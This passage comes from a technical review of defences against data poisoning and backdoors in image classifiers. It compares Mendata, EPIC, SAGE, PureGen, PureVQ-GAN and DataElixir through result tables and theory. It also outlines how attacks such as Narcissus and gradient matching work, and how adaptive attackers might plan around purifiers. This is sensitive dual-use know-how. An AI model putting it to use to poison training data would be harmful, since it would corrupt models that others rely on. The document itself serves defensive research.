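1. For 60 epochs, ASD regularly adds the pictures in each class that have the lowest loss.
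2. For the next 30, the pool consists of the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss.
3. In the last stage, ASD looks for clean pictures that are merely hard to learn. It trains a copy of the network for one epoch on everything and adds the pictures whose loss fell least, because the loss on poisoned pictures usually drops quickly.

Throwing away the labels of suspicious pictures works well when those labels are false, as they were in five of the six backdoors that Gao and colleagues used in their main tests. It should help less when the poisoned pictures are correctly labeled, since a network that learns from them without labels will probably guess the same labels.

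The fourth method, CBD, trains two networks. The first trains on the poisoned data for only five epochs, to capture the backdoor. The second trains for 100 epochs and weights each example so that what it learns is independent of what the first network learned. This can work only if the first network has learned the backdoor in those five epochs.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The accuracy figures come from the targeted tests, and those from the backdoor tests were within about a percentage point of them. The last row, which isn't part of the original comparison, shows how Mendata did with a reference set that required no trusted pictures.

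| Method | Trusted pictures | Accuracy | Targeted attacks that succeeded | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-NN filter | None | 86.4% | 3 of 20 | 9.7% |
| Friendly Noise with Bernoulli noise | None | 88.5% | 0 of 20 | 12.9% |
| EPIC | None | 88.4% | 5 of 20 | 16.1% |
| ASD | 100 | 78.8% | 2 of 20 | 17.6% |
| CBD | None | 92.8% | 17 of 20 | 86.7% |
| Mendata, clean tenth as reference | 4,950 | 91.4% | 0 of 20 | 2.8% |
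| Mendata, k-NN(3000) as reference | None | 89.5% | 0 of 20 | 5.0% |

The comparison that Huang and colleagues published is uneven because Mendata gets 4,950 pictures known to be clean, while most of its rivals get none. With the k-NN(3000) reference set, Mendata loses about two points of accuracy but still does slightly better than Friendly Noise with Bernoulli noise, and clearly better against the backdoor. That result is also biased, because it uses one of the better values of κ, chosen after the results were known. With κ = 4,000, three targeted attacks succeeded and the backdoor worked on 8.4% of patched images.

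CBD had no effect on these attacks, and ASD lost 13 points of accuracy. Both defenses were built mainly for dirty-label backdoors, and these results are little evidence of how well they work against those.

### Later tests of the rival methods

EPIC's score may be partly due to the settings Huang and colleagues used. They made a fifth of the data medoids, warmed up the network for one epoch and looked for isolated pictures every five epochs. For the same share of medoids in a 40-epoch run, EPIC's designers had warmed up the network for 20 epochs and looked every two. The designers note that a larger share of medoids needs a longer warm-up. In their own test, EPIC stopped all 20 attacks and accuracy was 89.1%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap as wide as 0 successful attacks against 5 would occur about one time in 20.

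Other groups' results fell in between. In tests by Han and colleagues in 2026, one in 20 targeted attacks succeeded against EPIC at ε = 16, and the model's accuracy was 87.9%. But EPIC had discarded about 20,200 of the 50,000 training pictures, including only 60 of the 500 poisons. Discarding the same number at random would have removed about 200 poisons. This fits the idea that only a few poisons matter, if the 60 that EPIC removed included most of those few.

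Han and colleagues also ran a k-NN filter that removed only about 225 pictures, yet accuracy fell from 94.9% without a defence to 90.1% with the filter. Removing 0.5% of the data can't plausibly lower accuracy by five points. The defended networks were probably trained under different conditions from the undefended ones, in which case some of the drop in attack success may not be due to the filters.

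Their own method, SAGE, shows how much a few known poisons help. An expert first verifies 20 clean pictures, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. SAGE then compares each remaining picture with these examples in the feature space of a separately trained network. It gives the most similar examples the most weight and removes the picture if the poisoned examples outweigh the clean ones. Against gradient matching at ε = 16, SAGE found 480 of the 500 poisons on average and removed about 900 pictures in total, but one in 20 attacks still succeeded.

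A curator who has already caught two poisons may therefore have little need to purify the rest of the data. SAGE can't start until two have been caught, whereas Mendata can work without any. Han and colleagues also assume that the expert makes no mistakes, and they didn't test what happens if a poison ends up among the clean examples.

### A contributor who knows about Mendata

All of these attacks ignore the purifier. Huang and colleagues also considered an adaptive contributor, who might make smaller alterations to keep the poisoned pictures close to the clean ones. Mendata would then see little difference between the two sets and change the data less. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by lowering the perturbation bound ε, using a clean tenth of the data as the reference set:

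| ε | Targeted successes, undefended → purified | Backdoor success, undefended → purified |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 89.5% → 2.8% |
| 12 | 13 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 59.5% → 3.4% |
| 8 | 9 of 20 → 2 of 20 | 36.0% → 8.4% |
| 4 | 0 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 7.0% → 3.5% |

The contributor's reasoning is partly right. Purification removed about three quarters of the backdoor's effect at ε = 8, compared with 97% at ε = 16. A contributor who expected Mendata to be used would therefore do better with the weaker alteration, though the remaining effect of 8.4% is still small. The two targeted successes at ε = 8 are too few to distinguish from zero.

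Huang and colleagues conclude that Mendata is robust to adaptive manipulation, but their test supports only the narrower claim that making the alterations smaller doesn't defeat it. They computed the poisons in the usual way, without accounting for purification. The contributor in the test knew that a purifier existed but didn't use any details of how it works.

A demanding test would let the contributor plan around everything the curator can't reliably keep secret. With Mendata, that includes the feature extractor, since the default is a standard network pretrained on ImageNet and Huang and colleagues suggest OpenAI's publicly available CLIP as another option. It also includes the rule for choosing the reference set, which a contributor could use to predict which pictures would go into training unaltered. The critic is harder to know exactly, because it starts from random weights and trains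 on random batches, but its training procedure is public.

A curator may be able to keep some things secret, such as photographs taken by its own staff. Testing Mendata against attackers with different combinations of knowledge would show which secrets the defence depends on. For example, if it failed only against contributors who knew the extractor, a curator could train a private one.

Other researchers have assumed better-informed attackers, at least in their stated threat models. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), which deals with trainers who reuse a pretrained network, assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the training procedure and the feature extractor. EPIC's designers assume that the attacker knows the defence and the network design but can't influence the random starting weights. They discuss how such an attacker might respond, but they don't test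 it.

Han and colleagues argue that SAGE benefits because an attacker would normally not have its extractor's weights or know which pictures were verified. They, too, leave adaptive attacks to future work. Liu and colleagues went further by including their defence's own noise when they made the poisons, but 24 datasets were too few for a conclusive result.

No comparable test of Mendata seems to exist. Han and colleagues and *PUREVQ-GAN* both leave it out of their comparisons, and no other group appears to have published a replication, so the evidence on how well it stops poisoning still comes from its designers' 2023 experiments.

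## Why matching might remove a hidden property

Mendata did best when its reference set was clean. The reasoning behind it has three premises:

1. A model trained on the reference set alone doesn't have the hidden property.
2. If other data is distributed like the reference set, a model trained on that data won't have the property either.
3. Small changes to pictures leave them useful for learning the task.

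If all three hold, a model trained on the matched data is both accurate and free of the property. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason to expect Mendata to work, but they claim only that the property is unlikely to survive. Mendata has no formal guarantee, and they leave purification methods with formal guarantees to future work.

The Mendata paper also offers a different explanation, that Mendata's changes should overwhelm the contributor's. If that is right, the reference set might hardly matter, because any large enough change would work.

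### A model that has learned too little

If every picture in the reference set is unaltered, a model trained on it can't have learned anything the contributor planted. The experiments do little to confirm this, because the models trained on reference sets were so weak. Those trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 were right only 56% of the time. They also put 6.6% of patched test images into the attacker's class, compared with 2.8% after Mendata. Most of the 6.6% were presumably ordinary mistakes, since the models weren't trained on any poisoned pictures.

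A contaminated reference set of about the same size looked just as safe. It had nearly the same share of poisoned pictures as the full dataset, yet models trained on it misclassified none of the 20 targets. Evidently, the models had too little training to acquire the property.

Matching the rest of the data to a reference set that contains poisoned pictures can bring the hidden property back. In one TinyImageNet test, about 52 of the 7,477 reference pictures were poisoned. Two of 20 attacks worked on models trained on the reference set alone. After Mendata matched the remaining pictures to that set, 16 worked, the same number as with random noise.

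In that reference set, 0.7% of the pictures are poisoned, compared with 1% in the whole dataset, and Huang and colleagues require a much cleaner set. But a curator can't directly measure the share of poisoned pictures, and a weak model's good behaviour doesn't show that the share is low enough. The argument holds only if the reference set would still produce a clean model when scaled up to the size of the whole dataset.

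### How a small distance can hide a poison

Suppose a contributor moves the feature vectors of 1% of the pictures by a distance D each and leaves the others alone. Moving those vectors back would restore the original data at an average cost of 0.01·D. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest possible cost, so the distance between the altered and original data is at most 0.01·D. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the reference set R can't change by more than that either:

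|W(altered, R) − W(original, R)| ≤ 0.01·D

So even if a curator brings the distance to within 0.1 of its value for clean data, every poisoned example could still be 10 units out of place.

The most effective poisons may be even rarer. The EPIC paper attributes the success of gradient matching to about 40 of its 500 poisons, or 0.08% of CIFAR-10. Moving each of those 40 by D changes the distance by at most 0.0008·D. The harm doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of poisons, as Shafahi and colleagues showed by causing a misclassification with a single poisoned image.

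By this arithmetic, a small distance doesn't prove that the data is safe, but matching could still work. Mendata moves pictures one at a time, and a good critic gives a misplaced picture a clear direction to move in, even if few others are like it. However, it is hard to train a critic to detect so few. If a manipulation doesn't change the extracted features at all, D is 0 and even a perfect critic can't guide a correction.

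The idea that harmful data must look different has a precedent in theory. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies the "semi-verified" model, in which a learner receives a large dataset and a few points verified to come from the true distribution. Only a share α of the large dataset comes from that distribution, and the other points can be anything.

If half the data is real and the other half is a shifted copy, nothing in the dataset shows which half is real. The learner can still compute both candidate answers and use the verified points to choose between them. In general, choosing among m candidates takes only about log m verified points. Charikar and colleagues used this approach to estimate an average even when most of the data was bad, with an error of roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the real data and α is the fraction of the data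 that is real.

Their reasoning resembles the case for matching. Bad data can shift the overall answer a lot only if it looks different enough from good data to be separated out. But their results are for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, and for overall answers such as an average. The second limit matters because a contributor who wants the model to label one photograph of a fish as a dog doesn't need to shift the overall answer.

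The theory is unfinished even for averages. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier algorithms produced candidates so inaccurate that even the best one had a large error. The best way to combine trusted and untrusted data was still an open question.

### Distances that do limit what a model learns

For some models, a small Wasserstein distance between two datasets does guarantee that training on either gives nearly the same result. *Performative Prediction* (2020), a study of models whose predictions influence the data they later train on, contains a proof of this. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) states the bound for any two distributions P and Q:

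‖θ(P) − θ(Q)‖ ≤ (β/γ)·W(P, Q)

Here θ(P) are the weights that minimise the average loss on P. The number β limits how fast the loss gradient changes when an example or the weights change. The number γ is the loss's smallest curvature in any direction, and it must be positive, a condition called strong convexity.

In outline, the proof starts at θ(Q), where the average gradient on Q is zero. Switching the data from Q to P changes that gradient by at most β·W(P, Q), by the same dual form of the distance that Mendata's critic uses. By strong convexity, the size of the average gradient on P is at least γ times the distance from θ(P). So θ(Q) is at most (β/γ)·W(P, Q) from θ(P).

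For example, β/γ is 1 when we estimate an average with squared loss, so moving 1% of the numbers by D moves the estimate by at most 0.01·D. A contributor therefore has to move those numbers a long way to have much effect.

The bound doesn't apply to neural networks. Their loss isn't strongly convex in the weights, so there is no positive γ. Gradient matching also exploits pictures where a slight change in the pixels changes the gradient a great deal, so β is very large for the pictures the contributor uses.

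Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, found a way around the missing convexity for a related problem. They proved that repeated retraining settles down even for networks, using the fact that common losses are convex in a network's predictions if not in its weights. But they had to measure changes in the data with the χ² divergence:

χ²(P, Q) = ∫ (p − q)²/q

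where p and q are the densities of the two distributions. They also showed that their result fails if the Wasserstein distance takes its place and the other assumptions stay the same.

The χ² divergence is infinite if P contains even a few poisoned examples of a kind that Q never produces, however close they are to real ones. The Wasserstein distance is small if the poisoned examples are few or close to real ones. A curator couldn't simply switch to χ², though, because it would be infinite for two finite sets of different photographs even if nobody had altered either.

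Other theorems bound a model's loss instead of its weights. Just and colleagues proved one for LAVA, in which the distance matters more when the loss changes quickly with the prediction or the prediction changes quickly with the input. *TimeLAVA* (2026) extends the bound to time series with the same kind of proof. The proof pairs training examples with clean ones according to the optimal transport plan, then splits each pair's difference in loss into a part caused by the inputs and a part caused by the labels. Mendata's distance leaves out labels, so at best it bounds the part caused by the inputs.

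Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, warn that most standard distances between distributions give no guarantee about the resulting classifier. They use discrepancy, the largest difference in average loss that any classifier under consideration would show between two datasets. Their algorithm compares several untrusted sources with a small reference set and gives less weight to sources with a high discrepancy from it. They prove that the classifier's loss on the true distribution exceeds the best possible by at most twice the weighted average discrepancy, plus terms for the complexity of the model and the limited amount of data.

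Poisoning 1% of an otherwise clean source changes any classifier's error rate on that source by at most one percentage point, so it adds at most two points to the bound. However, hidden properties hardly affect average loss, so these theorems help with keeping the model accurate but don't cover removing the property.

### What small changes can cost

Poisons can do harm through small changes to the data, so there is reason to doubt that Mendata's small changes are harmless. Mendata could create a poison by accident. Because it doesn't use labels, it can move the features of a cat picture towards those of dog pictures while the picture keeps the label "cat".

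This can't have happened often in the experiments that used a clean tenth of the data as the reference set, since accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and two points on TinyImageNet. But overall accuracy could hide damage to rare pictures. Suppose 20 of 50,000 training pictures show an uncommon breed of dog. A random tenth of the data has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of missing all 20. With only five such pictures, the chance is 59%. If the reference set missed the breed, it would appear only in the untrusted set, just like a planted pattern, and Mendata might alter it. If the model then failed on that breed, Huang and colleagues' reported accuracy would barely change.

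No defence can fully avoid this problem. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from any other feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" for other things wearing hats. The labels on the altered pictures were still correct, so it's unclear why a detector should flag them.

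Some triggers exist without any tampering. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to images of other things makes a classifier more likely to label them as deer. A clean reference set has these features too, so matching won't remove them. A model trained on clean data lacks what the contributor planted, but an attacker may still find natural triggers to exploit.

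Khaddaj and colleagues also list the assumptions behind existing defences. Some detectors assume that poisons form a separate group in feature space, and others assume that the trigger is small or that poisons don't help the model on clean data. Voting among models trained on separate portions of the data comes with a guarantee, but it works well only if the examples supporting each important feature outnumber the poisons. Many useful features are supported by only a few examples.

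Mendata assumes that the reference set shows how common each feature should be. If cats in hats are as common there as in the untrusted set, Mendata doesn't need to change them to match the two sets. If the reference set has no cats in hats, Mendata may alter those images, whether a contributor edited in the hats or the cats really wore them.

Khaddaj and colleagues assumed instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with it greatly changes the model's output on other examples with it. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight backdoor settings. They then discarded the most suspicious tenth of the images, or a fifth in one setting. Accuracy on triggered images, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%.

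An exact version of the method provably finds all the poisoned pictures and no others if its assumptions hold, but the tested algorithm only approximates it. The method needs no reference set, but it looks for a feature that many pictures share, and poisons aimed at a single photograph may not have one.

### Matching or mere disturbance

Liu and colleagues argued that poisons are fragile because each must reproduce a particular gradient, so a little more noise stops them from working. Mendata might work for the same reason, and its reference set might be incidental.

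The targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 fit that explanation fairly well, since random noise stopped most of them without any information about clean data. The TinyImageNet results fit it less well. With a clean tenth of the data as the reference set, 16 of 20 attacks survived random noise but only one survived Mendata, at about the same accuracy. Mendata therefore did more to those pictures than noise could at that accuracy.

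This favours matching, but random noise doesn't represent every kind of disturbance. Huang and colleagues compared the methods at equal accuracy but didn't equalise the size of their changes. Mendata makes most of its changes to the pictures with the highest scores, and pushes their pixels in the direction that moves their features. Random noise affects all untrusted pictures equally, and much of its effect on the features cancels out.

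Random noise may be less effective against the poison in larger pictures. Suppose the features respond roughly linearly to the pixels. A contributor can choose every pixel change to push the features the same way, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels, p. The effects of random changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with √p. TinyImageNet pictures have four times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, so the same noise would be half as strong relative to the poison. Friendly Noise might do no better, because its formula penalises changes that affect the network's predictions.

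Poisons could therefore be fragile on both datasets, but only to changes that move their features far enough. Mendata would then work because it moves the features far in a consistent direction, whether or not that direction leads towards clean data.

On CIFAR-10, contaminating the reference set hardly affected the noise methods but weakened Mendata against targeted attacks, probably because it made the remaining poisons look more normal to the critic. So the reference set seems to matter, but perhaps only for choosing which pictures to change.

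The backdoor survived purification better when Huang and colleagues weakened the alterations by lowering ε from 16 to 8. If poisons were merely fragile, the same disturbance should remove a weak one at least as easily as a strong one. The result therefore fits the matching explanation better than the fragility explanation, though the difference in survival could be due to chance.

A more direct test would repeat Mendata with the wrong reference set, such as clean photographs from an unrelated dataset. The experimenter would change the same pictures as in the ordinary run, and adjust the changes until the pixels and features moved as far as they did in that run. Random pixel changes of the same size wouldn't be enough as a control, because they would move the features much less. The test would also have to measure accuracy, since pushing pictures towards unrelated ones might stop the attacks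 by ruining the data.

If the attacks succeeded again when the data was matched to the wrong reference set, that would suggest the direction of the changes matters. If they still failed and accuracy held up, disturbance would be the better explanation, and a curator might be able to do without a clean reference set. Huang and colleagues didn't run this test. Their TinyImageNet results show that noise wasn't enough, but equally strong changes in the wrong direction might have worked as well as matching.

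## Purifying with a learned model of clean images

Mendata's critic learns how one dataset differs from another, so the curator has to train a new critic for every dataset. Other purifiers do most of their learning in advance. The curator first trains a generative model on data believed to be clean. This is a network that learns what pictures of some kind usually look like. The purifier then changes each untrusted picture to make it more probable under that model. It no longer needs the clean pictures, because the model's weights now hold what was learned from them.

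A generative purifier also corrects each picture on its own. Mendata has to detect 500 poisons as a small disturbance in a set of 45,050 pictures, and it can treat an uneven mix of classes as tampering. Correcting pictures separately avoids both problems, but it also means the purifier can't detect that something has become too common. If a contributor edited realistic hats onto a few hundred cats, every picture would look plausible, and a good generative model would leave the hats in place.

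### Walking downhill in energy

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, built two such purifiers. One uses an energy-based model, a network G that gives each picture x a number called its energy. Lower energy means higher probability:

p(x) ∝ exp(−G(x))

Training lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of pictures the model produces itself. To purify a picture, the curator repeats the step

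x ← x − s∇G(x) + √(2s)·z

where s is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The middle term moves the pixels towards lower energy, and the last term shakes them at random. This procedure is known as Langevin dynamics.

The step closely resembles the one in Mendata, but uses energy in place of the critic's score. The energy network takes pixels instead of extracted features and stays fixed during purification, and the step changes every picture instead of only the top few per cent.

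After infinitely many steps, the result would be a random draw from the model's distribution. Neither the poison nor the original picture would remain, so the label would usually be wrong. Over the first thousand or so steps, however, the picture tends to stay in the same region of low energy, so a picture of a horse still shows a horse, though not exactly the same one. Bhat and colleagues used 150 steps when the trainer trained every layer from scratch, because at about that point a purified poisoned picture became closer to its clean original than to the poisoned version. They used 500 or 1,000 steps when the trainer reused a pretrained network.

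### Adding noise and taking it away

The other PureGen purifier uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise gradually. The curator first adds noise in small steps,

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ)·xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ·z

where βₜ sets the amount added at step t. The network then runs the process backwards. The noise drowns out a faint alteration, and the network fills in fine detail that fits the shapes still visible.

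Diffusion models normally learn to undo 1,000 steps of added noise, enough to leave nothing of the original picture. Bhat and colleagues purify with only 75 to 125 steps, so they trained their model on the first 250. It can't generate a realistic picture from scratch, but it repairs damaged ones slightly better than a model trained on all 1,000 steps. In one comparison, classifiers trained on its output were 91.0% accurate, compared with 90.1% for classifiers trained on the other model's output.

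### Redrawing a picture from 512 codes

*PUREVQ-GAN*, from much the same group in September 2025, replaces the many small steps with a single pass. An encoder turns a 32 × 32 picture into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors. The model swaps each vector for the nearest one in a learned list of 512, called the codebook, and a decoder redraws the picture from the result. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real pictures from redrawn ones, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp images.

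The codebook limits how much information gets through. Choosing one of 512 codes takes 9 bits, so 64 codes hold 576 bits, or 72 bytes, while the original picture takes up 3,072 bytes. This limit is meant to leave room for the content of an ordinary picture but not for a carefully tuned alteration as well.

Experiments with different versions of the model support this. A codebook of only 64 entries reduced attack success to about zero. Models with as few as 5 million weights did too, although accuracy with them was about 88%, compared with 92% for models with 50 million. Removing the discriminator made the pictures blurry and lowered accuracy, but the defence still worked. The loss of information seems to stop the attacks, while what the model has learned about pictures seems mostly to keep them useful.

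The redrawn pictures reportedly differ from the originals by only about 2.5 pixel values on average (a signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels), which is hard to reconcile with this account because it is remarkably accurate for 72 bytes. The 300-million-weight model used in the main tests could have memorised its training pictures, but then it should have reproduced the poisons too.

### How much is left for the model to add

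JPEG compression also discards information, but it is not trained on data. It divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the fine ones most heavily. A lower quality setting means more rounding.

Bhat and colleagues compared it with their purifiers on 100 gradient-matching datasets and on Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor. To build Narcissus, the attacker needs only pictures from the target class, say "dog", and some unrelated public ones. The attacker trains a stand-in network on these, searches for one faint pattern that pushes pictures as strongly as possible towards "dog", and adds it to some correctly labelled dog pictures. A network trained on the altered pictures learns to treat the pattern as strong evidence of a dog. At test time, the attacker can add the pattern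 to any other picture to push the network towards "dog".

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures poisoned and ε = 8 for Narcissus. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Purifier | Gradient matching | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0% / 90.0% | 1.7% / 90.2% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0% / 91.7% | 1.7% / 91.8% |
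| JPEG, quality 75 | 2% / 92.7% | 1.8% / 92.9% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 5% / 93.4% | 5.8% / 93.4% |
| PureGen, energy model | 1% / 93.0% | 1.4% / 92.9% |
| PureGen, diffusion model | 0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 1.6% / 94.6% |

The small differences in the Narcissus column mean little. A classifier that gets 7% of pictures wrong will put just under 1% of all pictures into any particular wrong class, so all the results below 2% are close to the lowest possible.

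*PureGen*'s main comparison lists JPEG with 0% attack success and 90.0% accuracy for gradient matching, and 1.8% and 92.9% for Narcissus. Those results come from two quality settings, 25 and 75, but a curator who doesn't know the attack has to choose one. Quality 50 would have been a good choice for both attacks. The energy model's accuracy is a little over one percentage point higher than JPEG's at that setting, and the diffusion model's is slightly less than one point lower.

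PureVQ-GAN appears to do better, but its comparison reuses the same mixed JPEG results. It also trained its model on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data itself, while PureGen trained its main models on 70,000 separate ImageNet pictures. This difference may explain some of PureVQ-GAN's accuracy advantage. The gap between PureVQ-GAN's two accuracy figures, 92.8% and 94.6%, is also odd, because only 1% of the training pictures were poisoned in either test and each PureGen purifier's accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points between the two attacks.

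On harder tests, the learned models have a clearer advantage. Here too, each cell gives attack success and then accuracy:

| Test | No purifier | JPEG | Energy model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus on CINIC-10, a larger ten-class dataset | 62% / 86.3% | 19% / 81.1% | 8% / 82.4% | 5% / 79.4% |
| Gradient matching on TinyImageNet | 26% / 65.2% | 10% / 60.0% | 2% / 63.3% | 0% / 50.5% |
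| Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-100, last layer only | 98% / 70.1% | 8% / 50.4% | 6% / 65.0% | 9% / 54.5% |
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | 84% / 93.7% | 12% / 87.7% | 7% / 85.6% | 5% / 86.2% |
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10, ε = 8, whole class poisoned | 96% / 84.6% | 17% / 84.7% | 52% / 86.1% | 6% / 85.9% |
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10, ε = 16, whole class poisoned | 99% / 84.6% | 79% / 79.9% | 78% / 78.8% | 69% / 83.6% |

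The Bullseye Polytope result is the strongest case for a learned model. JPEG and the energy model stopped about the same number of attacks, but accuracy was almost 15 points higher with the energy model. On CINIC-10, 92% of the attacks on at least one target class still worked against JPEG, which isn't apparent from its average. The CINIC-10 comparison may be a little unfair to JPEG, because Bhat and colleagues reused the best settings from CIFAR-10 and didn't try stronger compression.

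Neither learned model is better in every case. The diffusion model usually removes more of the poison, but it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points on TinyImageNet. The energy model preserves more accuracy when there are many classes, but it did much worse than JPEG when a whole class carried the Narcissus pattern at ε = 8. Neither model stopped the strongest attack, and nor did JPEG. Alternating between short runs of the two models reduced that attack's success rate to 54%, after an extensive search for good settings.

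Poisons tend to have higher energy than clean pictures, so Bhat and colleagues ran the diffusion model only on the half of the data with the highest energy. Against Narcissus at ε = 16, with 1% of the data poisoned, accuracy was 90.5%, up from 86.2% when every picture was purified, while attack success stayed about the same.

JPEG compression adds almost nothing to the computing time. On the same hardware, purifying CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes with the energy model and 70 minutes with the diffusion model, while training one classifier took about an hour. A curator needs to purify a dataset only once, even if many classifiers are later trained on it. The purification times exclude training the generative model, which for the energy model took 150,000 updates of up to 100 Langevin steps each. *PUREVQ-GAN* estimates that its method is more than 50 times faster than the iterative ones, based on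 the number of passes per picture and not on published timings.

### Repairing the labels as well

These purifiers don't change labels, so they can't correct ones that the contributor has falsified. For example, purifying a picture of a bird with a small patch and the label "airplane" produces a clean picture of a bird still labelled "airplane". *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to correct the label too.

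Their method, DataElixir, starts by training a classifier on the untrusted data, backdoor included. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Each picture goes through five rounds of noising and denoising, with 150 steps in each direction. The method keeps the last ten pictures from each denoising run, which gives 50 candidates.
2. The backdoored classifier labels all the candidates. For a clean picture, the answer should stay the same. For the bird, it should change from "airplane" to "bird" once the patch is gone.
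3. Pictures whose answers change, or consistently disagree with the given label, count as anomalous. If one label has unusually many anomalous pictures, or their candidates get unusually varied answers, the method takes it to be the attacker's target.
4. Anomalous pictures with the target label are replaced by one of their purified candidates. If the classifier gave all the candidates essentially the same new label, the picture gets that label. For the doubtful ones, a new classifier trained on the data purified so far helps decide.

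With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method caught 97.9% of the poisons on average and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean pictures. The backdoors then worked 1.5% of the time, and accuracy was 93.4%, slightly higher than without the defence. About 98% of the labels in the purified dataset were correct. Zhou and colleagues also tested poisoning rates from 1% to 10% and attacks with up to three target labels, with similar results.

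The method depends on the classifier's prediction changing after denoising, so it suits poisons with false labels much better than those with correct ones. For example, a gradient-matching poison might be a slightly altered image of a cat that the classifier labels as a cat both before and after denoising. DataElixir would probably count it as clean and return it unaltered. Its detection score is also hard to interpret for clean-label attacks, because Zhou and colleagues count a poison as caught if its label changes, even though a clean-label poison's label was already correct.

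Running the diffusion model is the slowest part of the method. Each picture goes through five rounds of 150 denoising steps, for a total of 750, ten times as many as PureGen uses on CIFAR-10. Preparing the candidates takes about 65% of the total running time.

### Generators trained on the wrong data

Huang and colleagues did not test Mendata with an unrelated reference set, so it is unclear whether the direction of its changes matters. Several groups have run a similar test on generative purifiers, and the results suggest that a purifier can remove a poison even if it has learned little about the right kind of image.

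Bhat and colleagues purified CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, with diffusion models trained on other subjects. With a model trained on photographs of food, the Narcissus attack succeeded 1.7% of the time and accuracy was 88.4%. With a publicly available model trained on butterflies, the figures were 1.7% and 87.8%. A model trained on anime pictures did as well as the one trained on ImageNet photographs, with 1.5% and 90.9%. The energy model was even less sensitive to the choice of training data and lost little accuracy when trained only on flowers or faces.

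Zhou and colleagues got similar results with a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces. Five backdoors on CIFAR-10 worked at most 1.4% of the time after purification, though accuracy fell to about 90%.

For these attacks, how well the generator matches the data seems to affect accuracy more than safety. This supports the view that poisons are fragile and almost any sufficiently strong disturbance breaks them. But most of these attacks were on CIFAR-10, where JPEG also works well against Narcissus. It's unclear whether the same holds for larger pictures, where random noise did far worse than Mendata.

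Poisoned training data is a more serious problem than unrelated data. Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model on pictures that included the BadNets patch, then used the model to purify a dataset with the same patch. The backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time. The model had presumably learned that the patch was a normal part of a picture and restored it. Against four other triggers, the model worked as well as before, and it didn't add the BadNets patch to their pictures.

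A faint pattern in the purifier's training data does less damage. When Bhat and colleagues trained their models on data carrying Narcissus patterns for all ten classes at ε = 8, purification kept attack success below 2% at that strength. With both the training data and the attack at ε = 16, attack success under the energy model averaged 18% and reached 44% for the worst class. Under the diffusion model it was only 3%, but accuracy fell to 84%. PureVQ-GAN was trained on the same data it had to purify, and its good results show that a generator can tolerate training data containing 1% of such poisons.

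A curator can inspect a reference set, at least in principle, but can't easily tell what a downloaded generator has learned. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model to plant a backdoor in classifiers trained on the pictures it generates. The attack targets people who use generated pictures as extra training data, but a purifier's output also goes straight into training.

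Newer methods rely even more on outside models. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) blurs a picture to disrupt any trigger and then has a text-to-image model redraw it. The model takes the layout from the blurred picture, and a tagging network describes what the original shows with a feature vector and a list of words. In the paper's example, a patch on a photograph of a church makes a backdoored classifier label it "dog", but the tagging network still lists "church" and "clock" and nothing related to dogs.

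SemPurify needs no clean examples from the task, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the tagging network. The method is meant for pictures sent to a model that may already have a backdoor, so its results don't show how well it would clean a training set.

### Contributors who plan for the purifier

Bhat and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the energy model. They built 50 Langevin steps into the process that creates the Narcissus pattern, so that it could favour patterns that survive purification. They tried this for three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

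When they used the energy model only while searching for the pattern, the attack's success rate against undefended networks rose from 31% to 47%. After purification with the energy model, it succeeded only 1.3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence for the purifier, because the adapted attack clearly worked against undefended networks. When they also used the energy model to train the attacker's stand-in network, the attack succeeded just 3% of the time even without a defence, so that version provides little evidence about the purifier.

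The attacker also simulated only 50 steps, while the defence used 150. Someone with more computing power could simulate the whole process, average over many random runs and try attacks other than Narcissus.

DataElixir might leave faint remains of a trigger in the training pictures, and a model might learn those remains as a new trigger, which an attacker could then exploit. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running triggered test pictures through the same purifier to reproduce the remains, and the backdoor worked less than 5% of the time. The trigger in this test wasn't designed to survive purification.

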